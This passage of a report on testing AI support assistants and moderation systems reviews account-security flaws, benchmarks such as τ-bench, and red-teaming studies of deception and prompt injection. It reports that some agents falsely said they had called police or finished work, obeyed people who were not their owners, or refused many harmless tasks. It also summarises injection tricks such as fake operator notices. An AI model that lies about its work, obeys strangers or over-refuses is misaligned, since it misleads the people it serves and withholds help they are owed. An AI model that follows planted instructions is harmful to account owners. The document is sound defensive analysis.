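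AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow fixed most of the systems it hosts a week later. MITRE's public record, *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), followed on 12 January. The Hacker News (2026) reported no evidence that attackers had exploited the flaw. It could have had a wide reach, since nearly half of AppOmni's Fortune 100 customers use the two products involved. AppOmni calls it the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far, but the company also sells protection for ServiceNow's agents.

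The fourth step, comparing the paths, would have exposed the flaw. ServiceNow's interface for outside agents required a ServiceNow account, while the chatbot interface led to the same agents without one. Testers who sent the same request through both would have seen the first reject it and the second carry it out. But they would first have had to list the chatbot interface as a path to the agents, and that path was easy to overlook. AppOmni writes that people generally believed an agent could run only in channels where someone had deployed it, when in fact any active agent would run for a user with the right permissions.

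Testers could have found the shared secret by trying one customer's credentials on another customer's system.

GCVE's *CVE-2025-12420* classes the flaw as execution with unnecessary privileges. That describes the overpowered agent better than the missing proof of identity, and the demonstration needed both. ServiceNow changed the secrets and removed the agent. AppOmni warns that customers may have built their own equally powerful agents, so the same tests are worth running on each customer's system.

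### The McDonald's hiring assistant

About 90% of McDonald's franchisees use McHire, a recruitment site on which a chatbot called Olivia collects applicants' contact details and the shifts they can work. The company Paradox.ai built it. In June 2025 the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry spent a few hours examining the site, and they published their account as ian.sh's *Would you like an IDOR with that?*

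They tried prompt injection on Olivia and failed, apparently because the bot could give only preset replies. This suggests that Olivia would have passed a test that covered only the conversation.

The researchers then tried a login page meant for Paradox.ai's own staff. It accepted "123456" as both username and password and made them administrators of a test restaurant. While viewing their own test application there, they noticed that the site fetched each applicant's record by number. They requested a lower number and received a stranger's record. The records held names, email addresses, phone numbers and home addresses, along with a token that would have let anyone viewing the record log in as the applicant.

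Security testers call this fault an insecure direct object reference (IDOR). The request identifies a record directly, and the program returns it without checking whether the person asking is allowed to access it.

Carroll and Curry said that more than 64 million applicants were exposed. Their own test application was numbered about 64,185,742, and Computing's *McDonald’s AI hiring bot exposed 64 million applicants’ details* explains that the numbers ran in sequence. The figure therefore seems to count applications, and the number of people is probably lower because some will have applied more than once. The researchers opened only a few records. Paradox.ai counted seven, five of which contained personal information, and McDonald's told Communications of the ACM that the effect was limited because the researchers had viewed only five records.

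The third step would have found this fault with a single request. A tester logs in as one test restaurant and asks for an applicant who belongs to another. The second step, listing the paths, should have turned up the staff login, which belonged to a test account abandoned since 2019, according to Claremont Graduate University's *IDOR Case Study* (2025). The missing check on records was the more serious fault, because even with a better password on the test account, anyone with a legitimate McHire login and access to an inbox could have read every application.

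Paradox.ai disabled the login within two hours of the report and confirmed the next day that it had fixed both problems. It called the oversight isolated, though Krebs on Security (2025) pointed to other recent breaches involving the company's employees in Vietnam.

### OWASP's guidance on permissions and on AI

This fault belongs to a wider class that OWASP calls broken access control and still ranks first on its list of web application risks. OWASP (2025) reports that on average 3.73% of tested applications had at least one weakness of this class. The data come from more than 2.8 million applications, but they largely reflect what the industry can test automatically. Automatic scanners lack information about which restaurant may access which applicant's data, so the true share is probably higher. NVISO's *Integrating Abuse Case Scenarios to Improve Authorization Testing* (2025) likewise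 observes that penetration tests tend to overlook such flaws because finding them takes manual effort.

OWASP has a separate list of risks for programs that call each other, as an assistant's tools do. On that list, the McHire fault would be "broken object level authorisation". *API 01:2023 — Broken object level authorization* recommends checking permission on every request and using the identifier stored in the user's session instead of one the user supplies. It also recommends random record numbers, which would have slowed Carroll and Curry down but offer little protection in account recovery, where an attacker can name a target by a public username. A recovery tool also has no logged-in session to take an identifier from, so it has to accept the name the requester gives and make sure that a stranger can't gain anything by giving someone else's.

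OWASP also advises developers to write tests for this weakness, and a copy of its advice at netrunsecurity adds that they should not deploy any change that makes the tests fail. A company that follows this rule will sometimes have to delay a release because a permission test failed.

OWASP's newer AI Testing Guide (2025), released that November, has test cases for the application, the model, the infrastructure and the data. It argues that AI systems fail in ways that conventional security testing cannot address. This is true of models, but the Instagram and McHire faults were in conventional software, so a company that tested only for the new kinds of failure would have missed both.

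The AI Security Verification Standard from OWASP covers more of the software around the model. It contains 191 testable requirements at three levels and recommends at least the second level for most systems in live use. Beard's *OWASP AISVS 1.0* lists authorisation for each tool and a fresh check of the access token on every request among the requirements for agents. A company still has to decide what its tools should refuse. No general standard can settle, for example, how long Instagram should wait before sending a reset link to a newly added email address.

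### Faults that these tests miss

The tests can only be as good as the invariants they check. If a company counts any address as verified once someone confirms a code sent to it, its system can pass all 54 tests and still send a link to a thief.

They also miss paths that nobody listed. Test accounts may also be unable to reach the faulty code, because companies often try out a new feature on a small group of users or in a few countries. Meta's internal documents called the Instagram feature an experiment, and a test account outside the experiment would have reached only the older code. AppSec Labs reports any part of the grid it cannot test as untested, so that clients do not assume it is secure.

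Sequences are harder to cover than single requests. A system may correctly refuse to send a link to an unknown address and correctly allow a user to add an address, yet be unsafe when someone adds an address and then requests a link to it. Six actions give 6³ = 216 possible sequences of three, before any variation in requester or entry point. Testers have to choose the sequences that a thief would want to use, and may choose the wrong ones. Even a long list of sequences can miss faults that appear only when two requests arrive at almost the same moment.

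A request can satisfy the invariant and still come from someone other than the account's owner, because even a perfect permission check relies on the evidence it receives. If an impostor has passed the selfie check with a forged video, the account system will find a valid pass on record and let the request through. If a thief already controls the owner's mailbox, a link sent to the address on file goes to the thief.

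Calling the tools directly also does not test the model's behavior. A direct test might confirm that the account system rightly lets the assistant read the notes on a support case, but miss that the assistant would repeat them to a stranger who asks in the right way.

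## Testing whether the assistant can be talked into a wrong action

An assistant can also misuse a power it legitimately has, and testers can find such failures only by talking to it. They need three kinds of conversation:

- In a **policy test**, an honest customer asks for help and the assistant has to keep to the platform's rules. It might fail by removing 2FA without asking for a backup code.
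- In a **deception test**, the customer lies, for instance by posing as the owner of the account.
- In an **injection test**, the assistant reads material that contains an attacker's instructions, such as a document attached to an appeal. The customer in the chat may be entirely honest.

A good result on one of these tests is weak evidence of how an assistant will do on the others. An assistant that never breaks a rule for honest customers may still break one for a well-prepared liar, and one that resists liars may still follow an instruction hidden in a document.

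### Simulated customers and mock databases

People could play the customers, but a company that wants thousands of conversations after every change to the prompt can't hire enough of them. Most testers therefore have a second language model play the customer. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced the method that most later work follows. Applied to account recovery, it would run like this:

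1. Testers fill a mock database with invented accounts. The assistant gets its usual tools, but they act only on this database.
2. The testers write an instruction for the model that plays the customer. It might describe an owner who has lost her phone, can still read her old mailbox and is in a hurry. The assistant never receives this text.
3. They record the correct final state. Here it would be one reset link sent to the address on file, with nothing else changed.
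4. The two models converse. The customer model receives the assistant's messages but not its tool calls.
5. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the correct final state.

The assistant's wording does not affect its score, and it gets no credit for saying "I've secured your account" if the account record is unchanged. Comparing the final record with the expected one also requires no human or AI judge. The comparison works only if the instruction allows a single correct outcome, so Yao and colleagues ran each of their retail tasks more than 40 times and checked those with low success rates for ambiguities.

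Scoring by the final state of the database misses some failures. Yao and colleagues note that an agent might return an order without asking the customer to confirm, which breaks the policy but leaves the database correct. Two other gaps matter more for account security. Disclosing data changes no record, so an assistant that told a stranger the owner's date of birth could still get full marks. τ-bench checks that replies contain the required information, but not that they omit forbidden information. An assistant could also add a thief's address, send a link there and then delete the address, leaving the contact details as they were.

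Testers can close both gaps by treating sent messages and the change log as part of the state, and by searching replies for data the customer should not receive. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) describes a benchmark that does part of this. Its tasks list the changes the agent should make and the side effects that are forbidden, such as unauthorised privileges or changes to unrelated records.

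### Results with honest customers

τ-bench has 115 retail tasks, such as returns and exchanges, and 50 airline tasks. In 2024, GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. A successor, τ²-bench, added 114 telecom tasks in which the customer has tools too, as *MUA-RL* (2025) explains, so the assistant has to guide someone through a repair as well as act itself. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* puts Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3%, which leaves the telecom tasks with little power to tell the best models apart.

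The banking version is much harder because the assistant isn't given the policy and has to find the relevant rules in a large collection of documents. *Learning on the Job* (2026) reports that leading models had earlier completed about 25% of the 97 tasks. Even with the right documents in the prompt, the best model completed only about 40%. At the start of December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* listed Qwen3.8 Max first with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%. The benchmark may have changed between these measurements, so the rise is approximate.

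The best model therefore still fails nearly half of these tasks, although nobody is trying to deceive it. A task counts as failed whether the assistant does nothing or sends money to the wrong account, so the failure rate doesn't measure how often the model takes a dangerous action. A platform that builds its own version of the test should count wrong refusals, incomplete help and wrong actions separately, because only wrong actions can hand over an account.

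*J-tau* (2026), which presents a Japanese version of τ-bench, reports that the original still contains some unsolvable tasks and some without a single correct outcome, and that its way of combining scores overrates some models. It also notes that τ-bench is centred on English and that machine translation produces unnatural conversations. Another successor, *τ^τ-Bench* (2026), tests the ability to build a whole support agent. In ten of its 53 tasks, the client's software contains faults that the builder has to discover. These tasks are closer to what went wrong at Instagram than a test of conversation alone.

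The simulated customers also introduce error. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) concludes that they are unreliable stand-ins for people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared how simulated and human customers communicated, gave information, clarified requests and reacted on τ-bench's 165 tasks. People who have just lost an account may differ from a simulation even more than ordinary shoppers do, because many are frightened or unsure what happened. A platform should therefore have real people repeat a sample of its tests.

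### Succeeding in every trial

An average success rate does not show whether the assistant treats the same request the same way each time. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k to measure this. It is the chance that the assistant succeeds in all of *k* independent trials of a task, averaged over the tasks. If it succeeds at a task 90% of the time, its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43.

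To estimate pass^k for one task, testers run it *n* times and count the successes, *c*. They then calculate the share of all possible groups of *k* trials that contain only successes:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* trials from *n*. With three successes in four trials, three of the six pairs contain only successes, so pass^2 is 0.5. The older measure, pass@k, counts a group of *k* trials as successful if at least one of them succeeds. Every pair in this example contains a success, so pass@2 is 1. Pass@k suits programming, where a developer can try several versions and keep one that passes the tests, but a customer gets whichever version the assistant produces.

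GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks in a single trial, but only about 25% in all eight of eight trials. If all the tasks had been equally hard, the second figure would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2%. The failures were therefore concentrated in certain tasks, and GPT-4o completed others nearly every time. This means a platform can find the requests that often go wrong and send them to a person, which would be much harder if failures were spread thinly over all requests.

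Newer models are far more reliable, but they still score lower when they must be right every time than when they get a single try. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

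These figures are a reason to distrust a test suite that runs each case only once, though they can't be used to predict how a support assistant would perform. The questions involve no tools or longer conversation, and Kelly and colleagues chose starting questions that at least one model had got wrong. Varying the request slightly matters as much as repeating it, since real customers rarely use the tester's exact words.

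### Support assistants facing deceptive customers

τ-bench's customers sometimes ask for things the rules forbid, but they don't plan a lie to get them. Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, replaced them with a deceptive customer called CRAFT. CRAFT is a group of language models that studies the company's policy, prepares a false story to fit it and holds the conversation. The researchers converted 20 airline and 30 retail tasks into attacks and ran each four times. An attack counted as successful only if the assistant took the forbidden action, so mere confusion did not count.

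The retail tasks come closest to account recovery. The assistant had a tool for authenticating customers and a rule to use it before any sensitive action. The table shows how often GPT-4o, playing the customer, got the assistant to take such an action without authenticating the customer.

| Assistant's model | Ordinary simulated customer, one try | CRAFT, one try | CRAFT, at least one success in four tries |
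|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 2.5% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 6.7% | 15.8% | 26.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.3% | 18.3% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0% | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5 70B | 18.3% | 31.7% | 46.7% |

A platform needs a separate deception test, as DeepSeek-V3's results show. The model never skipped authentication for the ordinary simulated customer, even in four tries, but CRAFT got it to do so within four tries in a third of the cases.

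The results were much worse on the airline tasks, where CRAFT succeeded against GPT-4o in 70% of single tries, compared with 42.5% for the ordinary simulated customer and 50% for emotional pressure. A difference in the rules may explain this. The retail rule required one definite step, but whether an airline customer qualifies for a cancellation can depend on the customer's own account of their circumstances, which the assistant may accept without checking. A recovery policy that tells an assistant to "make sure the customer is genuine" resembles the airline rules, while one that requires a recorded pass from an identity check resembles the retail rule.

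Nakash and colleagues also tried repeating the policy during the conversation and telling the model that the policy outranked anything the customer wrote. Reminders limited to the relevant rules worked best. Even so, CRAFT succeeded within four tries more than 80% of the time, averaged over the models. That figure must refer to the airline tasks, because no model did that badly on the retail ones.

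All five models are now old, so these rates are out of date. CRAFT had the full policy, which made the attack easier than it would be against a company that keeps its policy private. But it did not learn from one try to the next, as a thief would, which made the attack harder. Most airline attacks sought a benefit on the customer's own booking, which is less serious than taking over someone else's account.

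### Competitions with human attackers

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports on the largest public test, a competition in March and April 2025 in which almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated settings. Some of the agents served the public and were meant to protect other people's records. In one example, a user got an assistant to disclose another patient's medical file. The other settings covered different harms, such as malicious code and illegal purchases, so the overall attack success rates do not measure account protection specifically.

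Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and about 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded. The competition's main measure is higher because it divides successes by user sessions, and one session can contain several attempts. This measure also separates attacks typed into the chat from instructions hidden in other material.

| Violation | Typed into the chat | Hidden in other material |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosing confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
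| Taking a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All violations | 5.7% | 27.1% |

Hidden instructions produced prohibited actions nearly nine times as often. An assistant that only talks to locked-out users mainly faces the attacks in the first column. If it also reads attached documents, profile texts or old support messages, it faces those in the second column too, so a platform should test every kind of material that can enter the prompt.

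Common attacks used text disguised as new instructions from the operator, the model's own reasoning or a notice that the session had restarted. Every model committed every type of violation at least once. Attacks that worked against one model often worked against others, especially models from the same company. A thief could therefore practise on a publicly available model before attacking the platform's assistant.

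Zou and colleagues later replayed 4,700 of the best attacks against 19 models. A single query produced violations in 20% to 60% of the settings, and for most models, 10 to 100 queries produced them in nearly all settings. Testing with the strongest known attacks, rather than typical user requests, is right for account recovery because one person who finds a good attack can share it on Telegram within the hour.

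Layered defences can make attacks considerably harder. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) describes a ten-day contest with 217 active players. About 98% completed the introductory task, but only about 34% completed the last one, which had several defences in sequence. Some players may have run out of time or interest. For a platform, the more worrying result is that over 70 people got through, because any one of them could publish a method for others to use.

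### Tests of a user's own assistant

Most of the newer studies concern an assistant that works for one person, reading their email or making payments, and the attacker is an outsider who contacts it. In account recovery, the assistant works for the platform, and the person it is supposed to help may be the attacker. Attack success rates from one situation do not carry over to the other, but the same models run both kinds of assistant, and some of their weaknesses are relevant to both.

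*SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models against an AI attacker that posed as a relative, a colleague or another trusted contact to get money or credentials. With advice from fraud specialists, the researchers wrote 160 tasks in Chinese and 160 in English. They ran each task once with social engineering alone and once with prompt injection added. The table gives some of the success rates on the Chinese tasks.

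| Model | Social engineering | With prompt injection added |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 16.9% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5.4 with safety instructions | 0.6% | 45.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.0% | 15.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 52.5% | 48.8% |
| DeepSeek-v4 | 75.0% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.3% | 86.2% |

The safety instructions reduced successful attacks on GPT-5.4 from 29 to 1 out of 160, but 72 succeeded when prompt injection was added. With Claude Opus 4.6, fewer attacks succeeded when prompt injection was added, apparently because the injected text made the attack easier to recognise. A platform therefore has to test the two methods together as well as separately.

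Refusals explain part of the good results. GPT-5.4 refused 45% of a separate set of harmless tasks, and 55% when it was given the safety instructions. An assistant that refused half of all locked-out owners would not be useful for account recovery. Every deception test therefore needs matching honest cases, in which the same request comes from someone entitled to make it.

Rates also differed widely between languages. GPT-5.4's rate was 43.1% in English and 18.1% in Chinese, and Gemini 3.1's was 52.5% in English and 38.8% in Chinese. The English and Chinese sets contain different scenarios, so language may not be the only cause. Even so, a platform that serves many countries can't assume that an assistant tested in English is equally safe in Portuguese or Hindi.

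Human-written attacks were much stronger than those written by language models. Against Qwen3-8B, the human-written tasks succeeded 84.3% of the time and the best AI-written ones 31.3%. A company that tests only with AI-written attacks may therefore seriously underestimate the danger.

Most tasks gave the models some way to check the attacker's claims, but each model checked fewer than a third of the claims it could have. Some reported calling the police when they had called nobody. Attacks succeeded much more often when the model had no way to check the claims, which is the normal situation in account recovery. Having the platform's software run the identity check is safer than giving the model a checking tool it may not use.

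*CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on phishing, in which a fake message or website asks for a password. All seven sent invented credentials to fake sites, even when the user had asked only for help sorting the inbox. In some tests, the phishing message concerned a real task, such as an unpaid bill, and the genuine site's address was available elsewhere. The models completed that task safely in 0% to 27.7% of cases. Most defences that reduced leaks also reduced how much legitimate work the models did. The exception was a list of trusted addresses with an instruction to check against it, which gives the model something specific to check, unlike a general warning to be careful. For most models, the list reduced both leaks and wrong refusals when the user had asked the assistant to log in.

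These leaks matter to platforms because a thief who gets a password and login code from someone's personal assistant will pass a platform's checks even when those checks work correctly.

Two other studies describe relevant failures, but neither measures failure rates for account protection. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), 20 researchers probed personal agents for two weeks. Some agents obeyed people who were not their owners, accepted a false identity or reported finishing work they had not done. The study describes eleven failures and several unsuccessful attacks but does not estimate how often such failures occur. *Beyond Detection* (Xu, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) gave five models 300 housing conversations, most of them scams, and asked them to protect the user. None explicitly endorsed an unsafe step, so a test that counted only harmful advice would have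 given all five a perfect score. Yet depending on the model, they intervened in 0% to 96.3% of the scams.

### How a low failure rate adds up

If an attack succeeds in 1% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore about 63%. The table gives the same calculation for other rates.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
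|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

For an attacker who doesn't care which account they get, the expected number of successes is more informative. The hypothetical script described earlier could try 4,320 accounts a day. If the assistant failed 1% of the time, the script would take over about 43 accounts a day, and at 0.01% about three a week. The same 1% failure rate does much less harm to honest customers, since 99 in 100 get what they need and the rest can try again.

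In practice, attempts may not be independent, so repeated attacks can succeed less or more often than independence predicts. If an attack depends on some rare feature of an account, repeating it against an account without that feature achieves nothing. But if the 1% means that one wording in 100 works almost every time, an attacker who finds that wording can reuse it and nearly always succeed. Attacks transferred between models in Zou and colleagues' competition, which suggests that this second case is common enough to plan for. When a test attack succeeds even once, testers should therefore repeat it many times, with small changes, before recording it as a rare failure.

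Small tests cannot detect rates this low. A hundred attacks without a success are still compatible with a true success rate of about 3%.

### Whether better models will solve the problem

There is some evidence that assistants will become harder to talk into a wrong action. In SEA, social engineering succeeded least often against GPT-6, compared with an average of about 54% across the 11 models. Special training can help even a small model, as He et al. reduced successful attacks on Qwen3-8B from 84.3% to 38.8% by training it against an attacker that improved along with it. Kelly (2026) reports in *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* that leading models improved significantly on that reliability test over six months. Part of that gain may come from how the researchers chose the questions, since they looked for ones that models from May and June 2026 got wrong.

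People can also still be fooled after learning to recognise scams, and companies employ them anyway. It is therefore fair to require only that an assistant be harder to fool than the support employee it replaces when judging individual conversations. This standard is less fair for a system that can hold thousands of conversations at once and can be fooled by the same trick in all of them.

The first reason not to rely on the model is that models' resistance to attack is improving too slowly. Against plain social engineering in Chinese, GPT-6 gave way in 27 tasks and GPT-5.4 in 29, a difference that could easily be chance. When the attacker added prompt injection, GPT-6 did much better than GPT-5.4, with 68 failures against 110, but 68 in 160 is still far too many for an assistant that can hand over accounts. Zou and colleagues found only a weak link between a model's general ability and its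 resistance to attack. Their tests date from 2025, so the link may have strengthened since, but the SEA results do not suggest that it has become strong.

Developers usually test a filter or a specially trained model against existing attacks, but real attackers adapt to the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger, adaptive attacks bypass defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model ignore its safety rules. A defence that stops every attack on a published list may therefore fail soon after release. The jump from one success to 72 against GPT-5.4 came from a much simpler change of method than these adaptive attacks.

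The two sides disagree mainly about how much models would have to improve. If social engineering succeeded a tenth as often against a future model as against GPT-6, the success rate would be about 1.7%, and an attacker making 100 independent attempts would still have about an 82% chance of succeeding at least once. A fixed check that sends reset links only to the address on file blocks every attempt to redirect the link, however the model responds. For actions that transfer control of an account, current evidence supports relying on the fixed check and counting the model's resistance only as an additional barrier.

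Strong evidence for the opposite view would require testing a support assistant with working recovery tools. Skilled attackers would need thousands of attempts, immediate feedback and time to adapt, and they would have to fail while honest account owners still got help. None of the studies above meets these conditions.

Better models still help, because fixed checks can't handle every decision. Ordinary code can stop an assistant from changing an address, but it can't easily judge whether a reply hints at what is in the owner's private messages, or whether a confused story about a lost phone deserves a human's attention. For these tasks, most of the protection comes from the model's own resistance to manipulation, which is another reason to keep private data out of the prompt until the customer has passed an identity check.

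## Measuring errors in AI moderation and account bans

Moderation systems examine every account, whereas support assistants act only when someone asks them to. A tiny error rate in moderation therefore produces many wrongful bans, even when no attacker is involved.

### From a flag to a closed account

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) makes large platforms publish how they moderate and how often they reverse themselves. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Instagram* (2025) and the Oversight Board's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026), from the body that reviews some of Meta's moderation decisions, together describe roughly this process:

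1. A user or a program flags a post or an account. Rate limits catch accounts that act faster than people normally do. Matching software finds near copies of material that Meta has already banned, and AI looks for new violations.
2. A classifier estimates how likely the content is to break a particular rule.
3. Depending on the estimate, the platform leaves the post up, shows it to fewer people, removes it or sends it to a human reviewer.
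4. A removal may add a strike to the account.
5. Enough strikes close the account automatically. Meta can also close one outside the strike system, on a case-by-case judgement of the user's behaviour.

Language models now handle much of the second and third steps. Older classifiers learned from thousands of past human decisions, whereas a language model uses the written policy, so a platform can change a rule by editing text instead of training a new classifier. The prompt in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) contains an instruction, the policy and the post, along with the account's name, biography, stated country and follower count. The model returns a verdict, and the software extracts the probability the model assigned to that verdict.

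*Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of Meta's review requests by June 2026. Meta aimed to reach 90% or more for some kinds of violation by the end of the year. Social Media Today (2026) reports that Meta's moderation staff for the EU fell from about 7,700 in March to about 5,900 in its latest filing.

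Meta's moderation policy is 26,298 words long, and that of Bluesky, a smaller social network, is 3,014, according to *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026). Neumann and Turk (2026) argue in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that giving a model the rules in a prompt cannot fully control how it applies them, even if models become much more accurate.

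### False reports and other attacks

Moderation is also part of account security, because impersonators and hijackers need their accounts to stay open long enough to deceive someone. They can keep collecting money or passwords through any account the system misses. Meta (2026) acted against 1.1 billion fake accounts on Facebook in the last quarter of 2025. Like support assistants, moderation models are weak against attackers who adapt. *EvoHarmBench* (2026) found that even strong commercial models remain highly vulnerable to someone who keeps rewriting a harmful post.

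An attacker can try to get someone's account closed by filing false reports or by breaking in and posting forbidden material. In July 2026, Instagram disabled dozens of accounts in Iraq after its AI acted on possibly false or malicious reports, according to the OECD's *AI Glitch on Instagram Leads to Mass Account Deletions in Iraq* (2026). This is weak evidence of an organised attack because the entry is an AI-generated summary and does not establish whether the reports were malicious. Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com and Tumblr, says in its *Transparency Report Update* (2026) that people increasingly use AI to exploit the takedown procedures in US copyright law and the DSA.

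Even an honest report is weak evidence of a violation. In the first half of 2025, Instagram received about 415,000 notices of allegedly illegal content under the DSA and removed or restricted the content in about 21% of cases. But a platform that discounted reports would miss real offenders. In the same period, people complained 685,300 times that Instagram had wrongly left up an account they had reported, and Instagram then removed 212,755 of those accounts.

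A sensible rule is to use reports to decide what the platform examines first, but to base the verdict only on the content and the account's behaviour. Meta says that people review all notices of illegal content and that it applies the first decision to duplicates. Resubmitting a false notice therefore doesn't give it another chance to succeed, but a wrong first decision also applies to the duplicates. Meta does not say whether it handles ordinary reports, which users make from a menu in the app, the same way.

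### Precision, recall and the base rate

Three measures describe the errors of a system that bans accounts:

- **Precision** is the share of banned accounts that really broke the rules.
- **Recall** is the share of rule-breaking accounts that the system bans.
- **The false positive rate** is the share of innocent accounts that it bans.

Precision and the false positive rate both depend on the number of wrongful bans, but precision compares that number with all bans, while the false positive rate compares it with all innocent accounts. The results can look very different. In a hypothetical example, a platform has 100 million accounts, of which 0.1% break a rule. Its system catches 95% of the accounts that break the rule and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent accounts, and the platform bans every flagged account.

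| | Banned | Left alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In violation | 95,000 | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| Innocent | 99,900 | 99,800,100 | 99,900,000 |
| Total | 194,900 | 99,805,100 | 100,000,000 |

Precision is only 48.7%, so more than half of the banned users are innocent. The system's 99.9% accuracy across all accounts means little, because a system that banned nobody would also score 99.9%.

The cause is the base rate, the share of accounts that really break the rules. In the next table, only the base rate changes and the two error rates stay the same.

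| Accounts in violation | Correct bans | Wrongful bans | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,750,000 | 95,000 | 98.0% |
| 1% | 950,000 | 99,000 | 90.6% |
| 0.1% | 95,000 | 99,900 | 48.7% |
| 0.01% | 9,500 | 99,990 | 8.7% |

The first row is realistic for fake accounts, which Meta estimated at about 5% of Facebook's daily users in late 2025. Accounts that exploit children are presumably far rarer. A company that mostly bans fake accounts could therefore report high precision overall even if most of its bans for a rarer, more serious offence were wrong.

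To reach 95% precision at a base rate of 0.1%, the system would have to flag only 0.005% of innocent accounts, a twentieth of the original rate. A second check can also raise precision. Suppose human reviewers clear 90% of the innocent accounts flagged and mistakenly clear 5% of the guilty ones. That leaves 9,990 wrongful bans and 90,250 correct ones, a precision of 90%. The reviewers would have to examine 194,900 cases, and the gain would shrink if they tended to make the same mistakes as the software.

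### Meta's accuracy claims

Meta published several results from early tests when it announced its new enforcement systems in March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) describes the systems as built on large language models.

| Claim | What it measures | What Meta left out |
|---|---|---|
| Caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams | Recall, relative to people | How much such content there was |
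| Cut the rate of mistakes in that area by more than 60% | Wrong decisions, relative to people | The starting rate, and whether it is a share of removals or of all posts reviewed |
| Found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught | A count of detections | The total number of attempts, and the false alarms |
| Cut user reports of the most impersonated celebrities by over 80% | Reports | The number of impersonators, including those posing as less famous people |
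| Cut views of ads with scams and other serious violations by 7% | Users' exposure | The starting number of views, and what would have happened without the system |

Catching twice as much could mean that recall rose from 5% to 10% or from 45% to 90%. The first two claims also interact. Suppose, with invented numbers, that review teams correctly removed 1,000 posts and that 10% of their removals were mistakes, or 111 wrongful removals. If the AI correctly removed 2,000 posts and only 4% of its removals were mistakes, it would wrongly remove 83. The error rate would fall by 60%, but the number of wrongful removals would fall by only 25%.

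The 7% reduction is the smallest figure in the table but perhaps the most informative, since it concerns what users saw and comes from a broader test. Meta later gave the Financial Times figures that were also more modest, saying that its models make 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and catch 10% more violations. These figures are compatible with those from March, which concerned selected problems, but they suggest that those problems were not typical. Some employees have warned that the change is happening too fast and with too little oversight.

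Meta publishes an absolute measure of its mistakes in the form of precision, the share of removals that were correct. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put precision at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, and said that about one in ten removals was an error. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives about 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram at the end of June 2026, which means that about one in 12 Instagram removals was still wrong.

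The 2025 report also says that Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content produced. This percentage covers the same mistakes, divided by a much larger number. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* quotes Meta figures of more than 36.5 million mistakes on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in that quarter, which together is over half a million a day.

Meta calculates precision by having people label a sample of the content it removed. Sometimes two people label each item and a third settles disagreements. Meta's *Precision* (2025) says that the measure covers "the majority" of enforcement actions. The measure concerns content, so it gives no error rate for closed accounts, and it doesn't cover violations that Meta missed. Social Media Today pointed out that a company that removes less will make fewer mistakes, and that Meta's proactive detection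 of bullying had fallen by 20%.

The overall figure can also hide a high error rate in one policy area. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of spam posts a quarter but on fewer than ten million for violence and incitement, so Meta measures precision separately for each area before adding up the errors. An average over time can likewise hide a short spike in errors. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) discloses that a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for "a very brief period" in late 2025.

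### Wrongful bans in 2025 and 2026

Reports of wrongful bans are easy to find, but few include proof that the ban was wrong. The best-supported cases are those where Meta admitted a mistake or restored the account.

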